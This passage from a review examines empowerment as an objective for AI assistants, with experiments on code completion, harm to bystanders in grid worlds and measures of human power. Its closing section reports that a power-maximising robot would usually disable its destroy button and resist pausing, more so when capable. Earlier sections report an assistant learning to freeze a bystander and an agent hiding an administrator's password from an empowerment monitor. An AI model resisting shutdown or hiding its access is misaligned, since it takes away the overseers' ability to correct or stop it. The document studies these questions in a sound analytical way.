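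A choice can have high entropy without being important. If nobody deletes anything, the later code contains whatever the programmer typed, so H(a | s⁺, s) is zero and empowerment equals the entropy. Choosing between two equally likely variable names then counts as one bit, the same as choosing between two equally likely algorithms. The estimator also isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so a step may look unpredictable even when the problem makes it obvious.

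The method needs only human-written text, without ratings or any check that the code works. The experiments used language models in place of human writers. For each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the researchers generated one solution with the same model that later simulated the programmer, and they kept the solutions that failed.

### Tests with simulated programmers

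Two language models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the programmer on 554 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each problem ran for up to 50 rounds. In each round, the assistant proposed a continuation, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, then added up to ten tokens of its own. The assistants were three smaller models, trained with a threshold of 0.32.

The researchers compared Empower with assistants trained to suggest the next 20 tokens regardless of their content, and with untrained assistants, some of which could suggest at most ten tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

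| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
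| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

The standard errors are one to two percentage points, so Empower's lead is clear except when Qwen3 8B helped Llama. The 2025 version of the abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, a figure the ICML abstract omits. Only one of the six pairs comes close to that, and the average improvement across all six over training on the next 20 tokens is about 107%. That baseline was also weak, doing worse than no training when Llama was the programmer.

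The researchers do not report how many problems the simulated programmers solved without an assistant. The programmers were larger models than the assistants, so Empower may have done well partly by interfering less.

The researchers also gave more credit for solving a problem with less effort, by multiplying each success by 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that took 300 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.88. Empower had the highest score in all six pairs.

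Acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps. In one pairing, where Llama 3.1 8B assisted the larger Llama, the programmer accepted 32% of suggestions from Empower and 54% from the untrained assistant with the ten-token limit, but solved far more problems with Empower.

### Eighteen programmers

The study with people compared Empower, using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same model without Empower's training and limited to 20 tokens. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, one about a player crossing a grid with lava squares and the other about a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without an assistant and then 15 minutes on it with each assistant, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

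| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| People who said they deleted less of its work | 17 | 1 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

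Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred Empower (p = 0.015), and its acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer it is 52% to 94%. The p-value is one-sided, so it counts only results in Empower's favour; the two-sided value is 0.031. If two of the 14 had chosen the other assistant, the one-sided value would have been 0.12. This is reasonable evidence that more programmers would prefer Empower to the other assistant, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how many more.

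Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rates. A test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent gives about the same value, but they came from only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. People rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted only about 17 from it, compared with 21 from the other assistant. If the accepted suggestions were of average length for each assistant, Empower wrote less than half as much of the code that people kept as the other assistant did.

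That may be what they liked about it. But the study can't separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of making fewer and shorter suggestions. A better comparison would be an untrained assistant that made suggestions as often and kept them as short. The researchers set the threshold at 4 for this study because people in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. At that level, the training text could include continuations with a probability as low as 6%, so this assistant learned to write much more than obvious continuations.

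The researchers do not report whether people finished more of the program with either assistant. Participants had already worked on the same problem for 25 minutes before they tried the assistants, so they probably knew roughly what they wanted to write. The study also did not include an assistant trained on ratings or an inferred reward, so it does not show whether empowerment works better than value learning.

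### Agents that finish the job alone

Empower suits a tool that completes code as someone types, but many programmers now give whole tasks to an agent that writes, runs and corrects the code. Ellis and colleagues suggest that such an agent could automatically take any action the user would predictably take. It would presumably leave other decisions to the user.

A long task needs a different stopping rule. Suppose a task involves 200 choices and the agent can predict each with 99% confidence. The chance that all 200 match what the user would have done is 13%, so a threshold on the whole sequence would stop the agent early. A threshold on each choice would let it finish, but predictability is a poor guide to which choices matter. The user may not care what the agent names 50 variables, even if the names are unpredictable, but may want to approve a predictable step, such as deleting an old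 database after copying it. To distinguish these cases, the agent has to know what the user cares about, which requires value learning.

Looking only at the next action also misses much of what an agent can do for someone. A person who can't program has no code to contribute, but an agent that can turn their one-sentence request into any of 1,000 working programs gives them about 10 bits of empowerment. Over a longer horizon, empowerment favours an agent that finishes the job, as long as the result depends on what the person asked for.

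### Empowerment as a measuring instrument

Researchers can also use empowerment to evaluate an AI agent rather than train it. Benchmarks need people to write tasks and ways to check the answers. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead use contrastive learning on text to estimate effective empowerment from a record of what an agent did and what happened next. They treat the model and its prompt, including any memories and written reasoning, as one policy, so the same model can score differently with a better memory.

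The overall score is an average over the states the agent visits. Separate scores for single states and actions show where its choices made the most difference. In text games and web-browsing tasks, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to do better.

Predictable behaviour within a single task lowers an agent's score, just as it lowers a person's. If a web page has eight links to different pages and the task requires one of them, an agent that clicks at random has 3 bits of effective empowerment, while one that always clicks the right link has none. It therefore makes more sense to compare agents over many tasks than on a single one.

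Song and colleagues measure the AI's own influence, so a high score may be a warning as well as a sign of ability. A sudden rise could alert a developer that an agent had gained access to something important. But if the agent kept an administrator's password for later, its score would not rise, just as an unused key adds nothing to a person's score.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by researchers at Apart Research, Stanford University and other institutions, tests chatbots on six behaviours that support users' agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write and check the simulated users' messages, then grade the chatbots' replies.

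The researchers found low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a model with a good average can still have a serious weakness. Models that were more capable or had more training to follow instructions did not consistently do better. This fits the earlier evidence that users often rate disempowering answers highly.

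The benchmark relies on the researchers' judgement of which behaviours support agency, not on a calculation in bits. An AI grader judges each reply, and it may have the same blind spots as the chatbot. But the benchmark can take account of how important a decision is, which Empower's rule cannot. If someone has said all week that they will accept a job offer, the acceptance email is predictable, so an agent following the rule would send it. A grader checking for deference on important decisions should give a higher score for leaving that to the user.

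### What OpenAI means by empowerment

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI "should maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future. They give no formula for empowerment, but they present these goals as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

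They propose that these limits should change as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their firmest promise is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That understates the demand for safeguards, but the commitment is so loose that outsiders would find it hard to show OpenAI had broken it.

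OpenAI proposes only one measure, *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to a model's average surprise per token in bits. A model with an average surprise of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity measures how well an AI predicts text, not how much people can do. It is also closely related to the quantity in Empower's stopping rule. As perplexity falls, an estimator can predict more of what a programmer will type, so the assistant writes more of the program under the rule. If a model could predict everything, the assistant would write the whole program, and the formula would show no loss to the programmer.

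A month earlier, OpenAI had addressed its models' behaviour more directly in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised its public guidelines for them around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which requires a model to work out what people want. The approach is therefore closer to value learning than to maximising empowerment, and it too has no formula.

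The Spec does give guidance on a case where the two approaches differ. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment might block the email, because the user could lose a friend or a job by sending it.

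Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict, so supporting agency will sometimes give way to another value. In the Spec, OpenAI commits to a standard that outsiders can compare with its models' behaviour. The company acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet this standard, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Neither text tells a model to maximise human empowerment as its own goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, had ruled out something similar. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our principles* also says the company may at times have to trade off some empowerment, which is hard to reconcile with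 maximising it.

The November statement is also about people in general, but Empower estimates the empowerment of one programmer at a time. Altman and Brockman do not explain how an AI should weigh one person's gain in empowerment against another's loss.

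## Harm to bystanders when an assistant empowers one person

An assistant can take options away from one person while helping another, even if nobody intends it. If a robot pushes a box out of its user's way, the box may end up in someone else's way. Yang and colleagues call this person a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant is not trying to help. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work.

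They define *bystander disempowerment* as the fall in the bystander's effective empowerment when a trained assistant takes the place of a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over the states that occur with that assistant, with later states discounted. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

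### Two corridors and a box

Suppose the user and the bystander have offices at the ends of two corridors. A heavy box can block either corridor or sit in an alcove where it blocks neither. An assistant decides every night where to leave the box. Each morning both people are in their offices, and each is equally likely to try to go out or to stay in. That choice carries one bit of information about where the person will spend the day if their corridor is clear, and none if it is blocked. The table gives the undiscounted totals over ten days, in bits.

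| Where the assistant leaves the box | User | Bystander | Bystander disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the three places, at random (reference) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| User's corridor | 0 | 10 | −3.33 |
| Bystander's corridor | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Bystander's corridor or alcove, by coin toss | 10 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Alcove | 10 | 10 | −3.33 |

An assistant trained only to empower the user could end up with any of the last three policies, because each gives the user 10 bits. Its objective doesn't favor the alcove, so if the bystander's corridor were closer, the assistant would probably put the box there.

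The bystander's measured loss also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Under the coin-tossing assistant, the bystander loses 5 bits of empowerment instead of 1.67 if the baseline is an assistant that always left the box in the user's corridor.

### When the losses must outweigh the gains

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which a trained assistant must disempower the bystander. The argument has four steps:

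1. Compare each action the assistant could take with what the reference assistant does on average in the same situation. An action is a *trade-off* if it raises the user's empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are above zero.
2. For each situation, work out how much likelier the trained assistant is than the reference to choose a trade-off. Add this up over all the situations it gets into, counting zero wherever it is less likely. The total, η, is in effect the number of extra trade-offs, and a high total is what makes them "systematic".
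3. Set an upper limit, ε, on what the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does.
4. If η × δ_B is greater than ε, the bystander is worse off overall.

In the corridor example, leaving the box in the bystander's corridor is a trade-off because, compared with the reference, it raises the user's empowerment by 0.33 bits a day and lowers the bystander's by 0.67. An assistant that does this every night, instead of one night in three, makes 6.67 extra trade-offs in ten days. The bystander gains nothing from the assistant's other actions, so they must lose at least 6.67 × 0.67 = 4.4 bits. They actually lose 6.67 bits.

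This calculation counts each day's loss separately. The paper measures each loss over the whole future, which can count the same lost day several times. Suppose the assistant uses the alcove for seven days and then blocks the bystander's corridor for three. The bystander gets 7 bits, slightly more than with the reference, because they gain 2.33 bits in the first week and lose only 2 afterwards. But on the last three mornings, the losses still to come are 2, 1.33 and 0.67 bits. These add up to 4, so the bystander would wrongly appear worse off.

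The theorem holds if each loss counts only once, but then it shows little more than that anyone whose losses exceed their gains is worse off. It does not predict how often an assistant will face such trade-offs.

The harm depends largely on the surroundings. In the open, a box does little harm because people can walk around it. On Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 grid, an immovable box lowered five-step empowerment by at most 0.07 bits. But a box blocking the only exit from a small room takes away every option outside the room for anyone inside. Bystanders therefore typically lose empowerment where the assistant can open or close a narrow passage, since a single move can free the user and shut someone else in. The same can happen without a physical passage, as when the assistant books the last free meeting room for the user and leaves a team that has to meet in person without one.

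### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues tested this in *Disempower-Grid*, a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander are programs whose policies stay fixed while the assistant learns. Each earns a point for reaching their own goal, which then moves to another square. Neither loses anything when the other succeeds, so their rewards don't conflict.

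The researchers first studied a few layouts that they had designed by hand, with four training objectives that ignore the user's goal and are based on empowerment or choice. They varied what the assistant could do:

- An assistant with a body that could push and pull boxes freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It never pulled the box back. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had simply stepped aside.
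- An assistant that could push but not pull helped the user less, but did about as much harm to the bystander.
- An assistant without a body, which could move any box by one square, also disempowered the bystander, although it could not get in anyone's way itself.
- When this last assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more and more during training. The more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had, presumably because a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the way.

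The bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives in each of these tests. The team then moved the goals in the first layout and added a key that each person had to collect before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

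The latest version of the paper adds a larger test on randomly generated layouts. Disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of these layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in other settings. The program that generates the layouts puts the user in a tight space surrounded by boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user has a lot of empowerment to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose. The definition also counts even a small fall in empowerment.

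The method of estimating empowerment could also understate the harm from assistants with bodies. The program fixes a person's first action, has everyone move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. The random movement avoids giving people a low score for predictable habits. But the assistant also moves at random in these simulations, so the estimate includes the effect of a box left in a hallway and leaves out the effect of an assistant that would keep stepping into the bystander's path.

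### Assistants that know the user's goal

Assistants can disempower bystanders even when their objective is not empowerment. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to get the user to their goal. They call this goal inference, although the assistants are told the goal and do not have to infer it. These assistants disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, depending on what actions they could take. The 96% was the highest rate in the whole test. The lowest rate, 27%, was for an assistant with a different objective.

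This suggests that much of the harm comes from serving one person and ignoring everyone else. Once the user's path is clear, an assistant that knows the user's goal has no more incentive than an empowering one to consider where the box ends up. Better value learning would not help the bystander if the assistant learned only the user's values. But the choice of objective still matters, because rates of harm differed widely between objectives on the same layouts.

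More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can only push a box forwards may have to choose between blocking the user and blocking the bystander, while one that can also pull may be able to put the box in an alcove. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, greater ability could let an assistant help its user with less harm to others. Ability is not enough by itself, though, since one assistant that could pull never pulled the box back out of the hallway.

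All of this evidence comes from small grids in which the simulated people never adapt. A real bystander might complain, move the box or ask the user to stop the robot. They might also give up and stop using the hallway, which would hide the harm from anyone judging it by the bystander's behaviour.

Assistants built on language models already affect people other than their users. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and counted 118 risks, only 27% of which had a remedy that someone had built or tested. Most involved problems such as leaked private information, confusion about who was speaking, or obeying someone without the authority to give orders. The review shows that designing for a single user causes problems outside grid worlds, but it does not measure how much empowerment other people lose.

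### Earlier penalties for side effects

Researchers had already looked for general ways to stop an AI agent from doing unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach:

penalty = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

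R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It ranges from 0 if the agent cannot reach s to 1 if it is already there. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing on its last step. An agent that pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out receives a large penalty, because it can no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else.

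The choice of baseline can affect bystanders. When researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of extra reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as:

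penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it pursued reward function i from then on. The agent's task reward is reduced in proportion to this penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent penalised only for losses could still gain reward by avoiding being switched off. The extra reward functions can be random, and five were enough in small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that one was enough in larger worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes the method as a way to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour.

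Both penalties depend on what the *agent* can still do, which may differ from what a bystander can do. If the assistant in the corridor example can always pull the box back out, it loses no reachable states by blocking the bystander's corridor. A version of relative reachability that ignores how long things take would then assign no penalty, even though the bystander cannot leave their office.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty for disempowerment would miss some side effects, because empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another. If an assistant blocks a bystander's way to the kitchen and opens a broom cupboard, the bystander can still reach the same number of places. Relative reachability, calculated for the bystander, would count the loss of the kitchen because a gain in one place does not cancel a loss in another. It would still treat the kitchen and the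 cupboard as equally important unless someone supplied weights, which the researchers suggest learning from people.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment was on average 2% higher than with a random assistant. In the rest, it did not change significantly.

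But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them, while the bystander earned significantly more. The paper compares the new objective with a random assistant in only one layout, where both people still did better under the new objective. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, and Yang and colleagues leave that question open. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place.

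An agent can help others while giving up very little of its own reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplied other agents' expected rewards by a "caring coefficient" and added them to an agent's own. In one test, two agents needed the same key to finish a job. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent kept the key and scored −24, while the second was stuck and scored −123. With any coefficient between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90. Above 1, it let the other agent go first, which swapped their scores without changing the total.

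Their method requires an estimate of what the others want, so it brings back part of the value-learning problem. Caring a lot about one bystander can also harm another. In a second example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for someone's garden gave up 50 points to build a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

One version of their reward penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but does not reward it for making them better off. An assistant's objective could similarly penalise it for leaving a bystander less empowered than the reference assistant would, without rewarding it for leaving them more empowered. In the corridor example, the assistant would then put the box in the alcove without reducing the user's empowerment. It would also be freer to concentrate on the user than if it had to maximise the sum.

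Without the alcove, one person is always shut in, and the sum is 10 bits whatever the assistant does. Blocking the bystander's corridor for all ten days scores the same as blocking each corridor for five. The assistant will prefer the fairer arrangement only if its rule for combining people's scores penalises inequality, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does.

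## Measuring power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham object to measuring empowerment in bits because it is unclear what a number of bits means for what people can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaces channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could attain, weighted by how reliably they could attain them. The robot tries to raise a combined score for everyone it affects, including bystanders. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the formulas and derives most of them from axioms, which are properties they think any such measure should have.

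### Capabilities and gradual disempowerment

The idea draws on economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their income or satisfaction. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Applying the approach usually means listing the capabilities that matter most. Heitzig and Potham think such a list is hard to compile, so they count any condition of the world that a person might want to bring about.

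Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because these systems depend on human participation. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI replaces that labour, people lose influence as workers and as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and automated security forces would be less likely than human ones to refuse its orders. Culture may adapt to AI as AI produces and spreads more of it. These losses reinforce each other, for instance when companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The result could be a permanent loss of human control, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

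*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If the scenarios are right, giving individual robots a better objective would only partly solve the problem, because a company whose AI protected everyone's power might lose business to one whose AI did not. But Kulveit and colleagues also call for ways to measure disempowerment, and a score for human power could help with that even if no robot maximises it.

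### From one goal to one person

A goal in this model is a set of states, such as all the states in which someone is at the desk. The 2026 paper scores a person's ability to attain goal g from state s as follows:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γₕ · expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise

The score is zero if everything ends before the person attains the goal. The expectation depends on what the person would do if they had that goal, and on how the robot and everyone else behave. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to attain in ten steps scores 0.90, and one they have only a 50% chance of attaining at that point scores 0.45. The main axiom is that a state's score depends only on the scores of the possible next states and their probabilities. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig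 and Potham say they chose the easiest one to work with.

A person's individual power combines these scores:

Iₕ(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

| What the person can attain | Power with ζ = 1 (bits) | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two goals, each for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four goals, each with a 50% chance | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three goals, each with an 80% chance | 1.26 | 0.94 |
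| 13 goals, one of which a machine picks at random | 0 | −3.70 |

(The examples leave out the goal of being where one already is. The 2026 paper normally includes such a goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.)

The logarithm makes the power from two unrelated situations add up. An axiom that the paper calls *reliability preference* requires power to rise if a person gets better at attaining an easy goal and equally worse at attaining a hard one, which forces the exponent ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With ζ = 2, someone who fully controls which of 13 things happens has 3.70 bits, and someone who leaves it entirely to chance has −3.70. The measures of choice discussed earlier would give both people 3.70.

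This preference can make the measure misleading. With ζ = 2, raising one goal's chance from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising another's from zero to 10% adds only 0.01. The two changes are equally useful to someone who is equally likely to want either goal. In the table, the two certain goals score higher than the three goals at 80%, although the three are better for someone who may want any of them. Empowerment gave the same wrong ranking in Ji and colleagues' example, by a wider margin. With ζ below about 1.8, the new measure scores the three goals higher.

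### Combining people

The next formula combines everyone's power at one moment:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · Iₕ(s)), summed over all people h

The main axiom is the *Pigou–Dalton principle* from welfare economics, which requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each score 2.0 together, while people with 5 bits and 1 bit score 0.91. In the corridor example, if an assistant without an alcove blocks the same person's corridor every day, that person has 0 bits, the other has 1, and the score is always −0.58. If it blocks each corridor on alternate days, the person shut in today can still go out tomorrow. With γₕ = 0.99 a day, that person has 0.99 bits and the score is about −0.01, so the assistant would alternate. With an alcove, it would leave both corridors clear and score 0.

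The parameter ξ also determines how well the formula protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for taking that person's last bit away. Gains to two people can make up for it if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting the last bit against gains to a million people would require a ξ of about 20, and a robot with a ξ that high would attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

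The total also falls whenever the population grows, however powerful the new person is. For example, the total is 3.0 for one person at 3 bits and 2.0 for two such people. A robot that could affect how many people were born would therefore score higher if fewer were, though this doesn't matter in the model, where the set of people is fixed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale uses would raise questions of population ethics.

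### Combining moments, and choosing softly

The long-term score combines P over all the moments to come and averages over what might happen:

L(s) = −log₂ of the expected value of [Σₜ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η · P(sₜ))]^ρ

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, η sets how much it prefers steady power to power that rises and falls, and ρ sets how much it dislikes uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, with η = ρ = 1, two moments at 2 bits score 1.0, while one at 1 bit and one at 3 bits score 0.68. The main axiom is that multiplying everyone's chances of attaining every goal by the same factor should not change which future the robot prefers. This leaves three kinds of formula, which reward fluctuations in power, are neutral to them, or penalise them. Heitzig and Potham chose the kind that penalises them.

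Because every moment adds to the sum, the formula scores a future that ends early higher than a longer one with the same power throughout. One moment at 2 bits scores 2.0, while four such moments score 0. A designer would therefore have to represent a catastrophe as a long period in which people have no power, rather than ending the model when it occurs.

The robot then chooses each action a with a probability that rises with Q(s, a), the long-term score it expects after that action:

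π(a | s) ∝ 2^(β · Q(s, a))

With β = 5, the robot is 32 times less likely to choose an action that scores one bit lower. Heitzig and Potham call this *soft* maximisation. They use it because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser might drive those to terrible levels for a slightly better score. The robot's model of the world will also contain errors, and some exploration helps correct them.

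But a soft maximiser sometimes does things it has correctly judged to be bad. At β = 5, if it repeatedly chooses between two actions and one is 2 bits worse, it will take the worse one about once in 1,000 times. That may be acceptable for a clumsy action but not for an irreversible one. The 2025 paper describes a robot that opens boxes of switches and has some probability of pressing one that destroys the world. The paper proposes that the robot plan as if it will make many mistakes, then act more carefully than the plan assumed.

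### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham describe many behaviours that they expect from this objective, but the support for them varies.

| Behaviour | Support | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetches a key, opens a door and steps aside | Simulated | One person on one small map |
| Commits itself to following orders | Proved | One perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action |
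| Limits how many options it offers | Proved for a toy case | One person who chooses with some noise |
| Asks for confirmation | Computed in a toy case | One person with a fixed error rate |
| Allows itself to be paused but not destroyed | Computed in a toy case | One person who uses the buttons at random |
| Shares resources equally | Computed in a toy case | Two people, each gaining power steadily from resources |
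| Follows social norms | Argued | Most people expect others to follow them |
| Avoids irreversible change | Argued | The robot cares about later power |

In the simulation, a person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This confirms that a learning algorithm can work with the objective, but not that the objective is better than the alternatives, since Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruistic agent also learned to open a door, using a much simpler reward. Because the simulation included only one person, it could not test the formula for combining different people's power.

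The result about orders is more distinctive. In one toy case, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person might want either. If the robot just does A, the person can attain one goal for certain, so their power is 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess and has a 50% chance of attaining each goal, so their power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to doing the labelled task, a rational person gets whichever task they want, and their power is 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to make its responses clear in advance and do as it is told.

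The number of options matters because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is now how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer 19 options, giving the person 2.4 bits of power. Five options would give 1.8 bits. If 100 were available, an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer them all, but the person would usually pick the wrong one and have only 1.5 bits.

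A person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each exchange reduces a goal's value by 1%, obeying at once gives a score of 0.89 for either goal. Asking for one confirmation raises the score to 0.964, while asking for two gives 0.958. The 2025 paper recommended two because its formula left out the delay from the final, successful round. This robot asks only because the person might have given the wrong order, so it would ask just as often after 100 identical orders unless its model of the person's error rate changed. By contrast, a robot in an assistance game asks because it does not know what the person wants, and it stops asking as it learns.

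The case for sharing resources depends on how much power each extra unit gives a person. If there are ten units and each is worth one bit, an even split between two people scores 4 bits, while giving everything to one person scores about 0. But if each extra unit is worth much more than the last, the robot may give one person everything.

### Pausing and destroying the robot

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would produce it without a separate rule. In their model, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button adds to the person's power, because pausing or destroying the robot is one of the things they might want to do. But the person can attain fewer goals while the robot is paused, and destroying it ends its help for good. The 2026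 paper finds that the robot would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working.

The more useful the robot is, the less pausing it will accept. If someone can attain 100 goals with its help and 90 without, the paper's formulas imply that it will leave the pause button working only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in 11. If they can attain only 50 without it, the limit is about one step in 100. In the first case, with a 1% chance of being paused, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the person to press that button less than about once in 1,200 steps.

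This is much weaker than what people usually mean by corrigibility. The model treats the presses as random, so the robot learns nothing from them, whereas a robot in an assistance game can take an attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong. In this model, if a person often pressed pause because the robot kept making mistakes, the robot would only have a stronger reason to disable the button. The most capable robots would also have the strongest reason to keep running.

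Heitzig and Potham suggest that, to stop people depending on the robot too much, it could assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even minimising human power. This assumption might also give the robot a reason to keep a destroy button working, though they don't calculate that effect.

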